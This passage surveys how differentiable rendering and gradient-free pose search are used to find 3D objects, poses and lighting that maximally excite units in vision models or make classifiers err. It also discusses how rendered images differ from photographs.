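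One remedy keeps the picture sharp and estimates the gradient from neighbouring pixels. *Soft Rasterizer* (2019) instead blurs the selection, so every triangle contributes to a pixel, with less weight the farther away it is. In a simplified version, the pixel's whiteness is σ(d/b), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, d is how far the white triangle extends past the pixel, and b is the amount of blur. If the triangle ends one pixel short, d is −1. With b = 1, the whiteness is 0.27 and the gradient is 0.20, which is enough to move the triangle towards the pixel. With b = 0.1, the picture is almost sharp, but the gradient is only 0.0005. More blur gives more useful gradients but a less realistic picture.

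Blurring doesn't help with changes that have no intermediate stages, such as replacing a mug with a bowl or adding a second chair. A researcher has to try these separately.

### Objects that maximally excite a unit

*Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) used a differentiable renderer to synthesise what neuroscientists call maximally exciting inputs. Each unit is a model's prediction of how one neuron in macaque V4, an area of the visual cortex, responds to pictures. The model is built on a ResNet-50, but these are not units of a classifier.

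Their program starts with a flat sheet or a sphere made of triangles and optimises only its shape. The camera, lamp, surface colour and grey background stay fixed. At each step, it renders the object, calculates the gradient of the unit's activation and moves the corners of the triangles. To keep the surface from tearing into spikes, a movement at one point also carries its neighbours along:

Δv = Σ_k δ_k exp(−‖v − c_k‖² / 2σ_k²)

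Here δ_k is the movement at point c_k, and σ_k sets how far its effect spreads. A corner at a distance of σ_k moves 61% as far as the point itself. Four penalties also discourage rough surfaces, uneven edges, uneven triangles and edges that change direction.

In a test on simulated cells whose preferred patterns were known in advance, the method recovered those patterns. For the V4 models, the rendered objects resembled the images that a pixel-based method had produced for the same units, but activated the units less strongly. Elumalai and colleagues attribute this to the missing texture, since V4 neurons seem to respond to texture as well as shape. The fixed camera and lamp could also contribute, for the same reason that no angle in the box example reached 3. Elumalai and colleagues selected neurons whose pixel-based images looked like shapes, so the difference in activation could be larger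 for other neurons.

Once an object has been optimised, one can rotate it or move the lamp, which would be difficult with a pixel-based image. When Elumalai and colleagues gave pixel-based images to a network that reconstructs objects in three dimensions, the results had no meaningful structure. Unit 521 tolerated moderate rotations of its optimised object but responded strongly only when the light came from near the front, especially the upper right. The curved shape remained visible under almost every light, so the unit must depend on shading as well as shape.

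The closest experiments on classifiers had other aims. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*, optimised the surface pattern of an object, such as a car, to raise a classifier's confidence in the correct class from many angles and under different lights. This amounts to activation maximisation for an output unit with the object's shape held fixed, though the aim was to make the object easier to recognise. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) used gradients to change the lighting and shape of objects so that a ResNet-101 would misclassify them. This worked when 147 parameters described the light, but it was harder with a model of natural skylight that had only three. A more realistic range of scenes thus gives the optimisation fewer ways to succeed.

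*NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025) applies a similar idea to a network that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation. It trains a three-dimensional model of the spacecraft until the network can estimate both from renders of it. The renders mainly showed structural edges and asymmetrical parts such as antennas, which suggests that the network relies on them.

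### Searching over poses without gradients

Optimising a scene with only a few settings doesn't require a differentiable renderer. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched over the position and rotation of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, for poses that Inception-v3 misclassified. In random poses, which included objects upside down or far from the camera, the classifier was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object. It was right 83% of the time in 36 ordinary views of each object, so the low figure mostly reflects poses that are rare in photographs.

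They also tried to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class by changing only the pose, which is a form of activation maximisation of an output unit. They compared random search with two kinds of gradient, one from a differentiable renderer and one estimated by finite differences. The finite-difference method renders the object twice for each setting, once with the setting slightly higher and once slightly lower.

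| Method | Trials that reached the chosen class | Probability of the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

Finite differences did best, even though the chosen classes were the ones random search had found most often. The result for the differentiable renderer is not directly comparable with the others, and the renderer's gradients were noisy. The renderer also dates from 2018, so its result is weak evidence about current renderers such as PyTorch3D and Mitsuba 3, which *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) describes.

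*In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) uses an evolutionary search over ten camera settings. The search randomly varies the current settings, continues from the new ones, and stops when the classifier fails or after 15 rounds.

Such searches work with any simulator and any unit, but they become slow as the number of settings grows. Alcorn and colleagues described a pose with nine numbers, so one step with finite differences took 18 renders. Their objects had about 10,000 triangles on average, and optimising the shape of one in the same way would take roughly 30,000 renders per step, whereas a differentiable renderer needs one backward pass. For poses, searching is simpler and avoids the problem of missing gradients, but for shapes and textures there is little alternative to gradients.

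### The library and the renderer

A search can find only the objects in its library, or deformed versions of them. If the library contains spotted dogs but no spotted fabric, a unit that responds to spots could be mislabelled "Dalmatian". Varying the angle and light of every spotted dog could then make the label look more convincing, because the unit would keep responding from every side. Aubry and Russell's five kinds of furniture and vehicles can't reveal a unit's response to fur.

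Rendered pictures also differ from photographs in ways that may affect a unit. The 11 networks in *PUG* scored between 63% and 86% on ImageNet photographs but never above 57% for any factor on the renders. Unusual settings probably explain part of this gap and unnatural rendering another part, but we can't tell from the accuracies how large each part is. Alcorn and colleagues measured high accuracy on renders of objects in ordinary views, so renders aren't always hard to classify. However, they had bought about 100 object models and kept the 30 that did best in similar checks.

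Leclerc and colleagues compared a classifier's results on renders and photographs of the same scenes. For each of several objects, they took five renders that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then recreated the scenes with real objects in a studio and photographed them. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both; if the results were unrelated, this would happen half the time. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, possibly because their surfaces are harder to render accurately. The test compared only whether the classifier's answers were correct, so an inner unit's activation could still differ between a render and its photograph.
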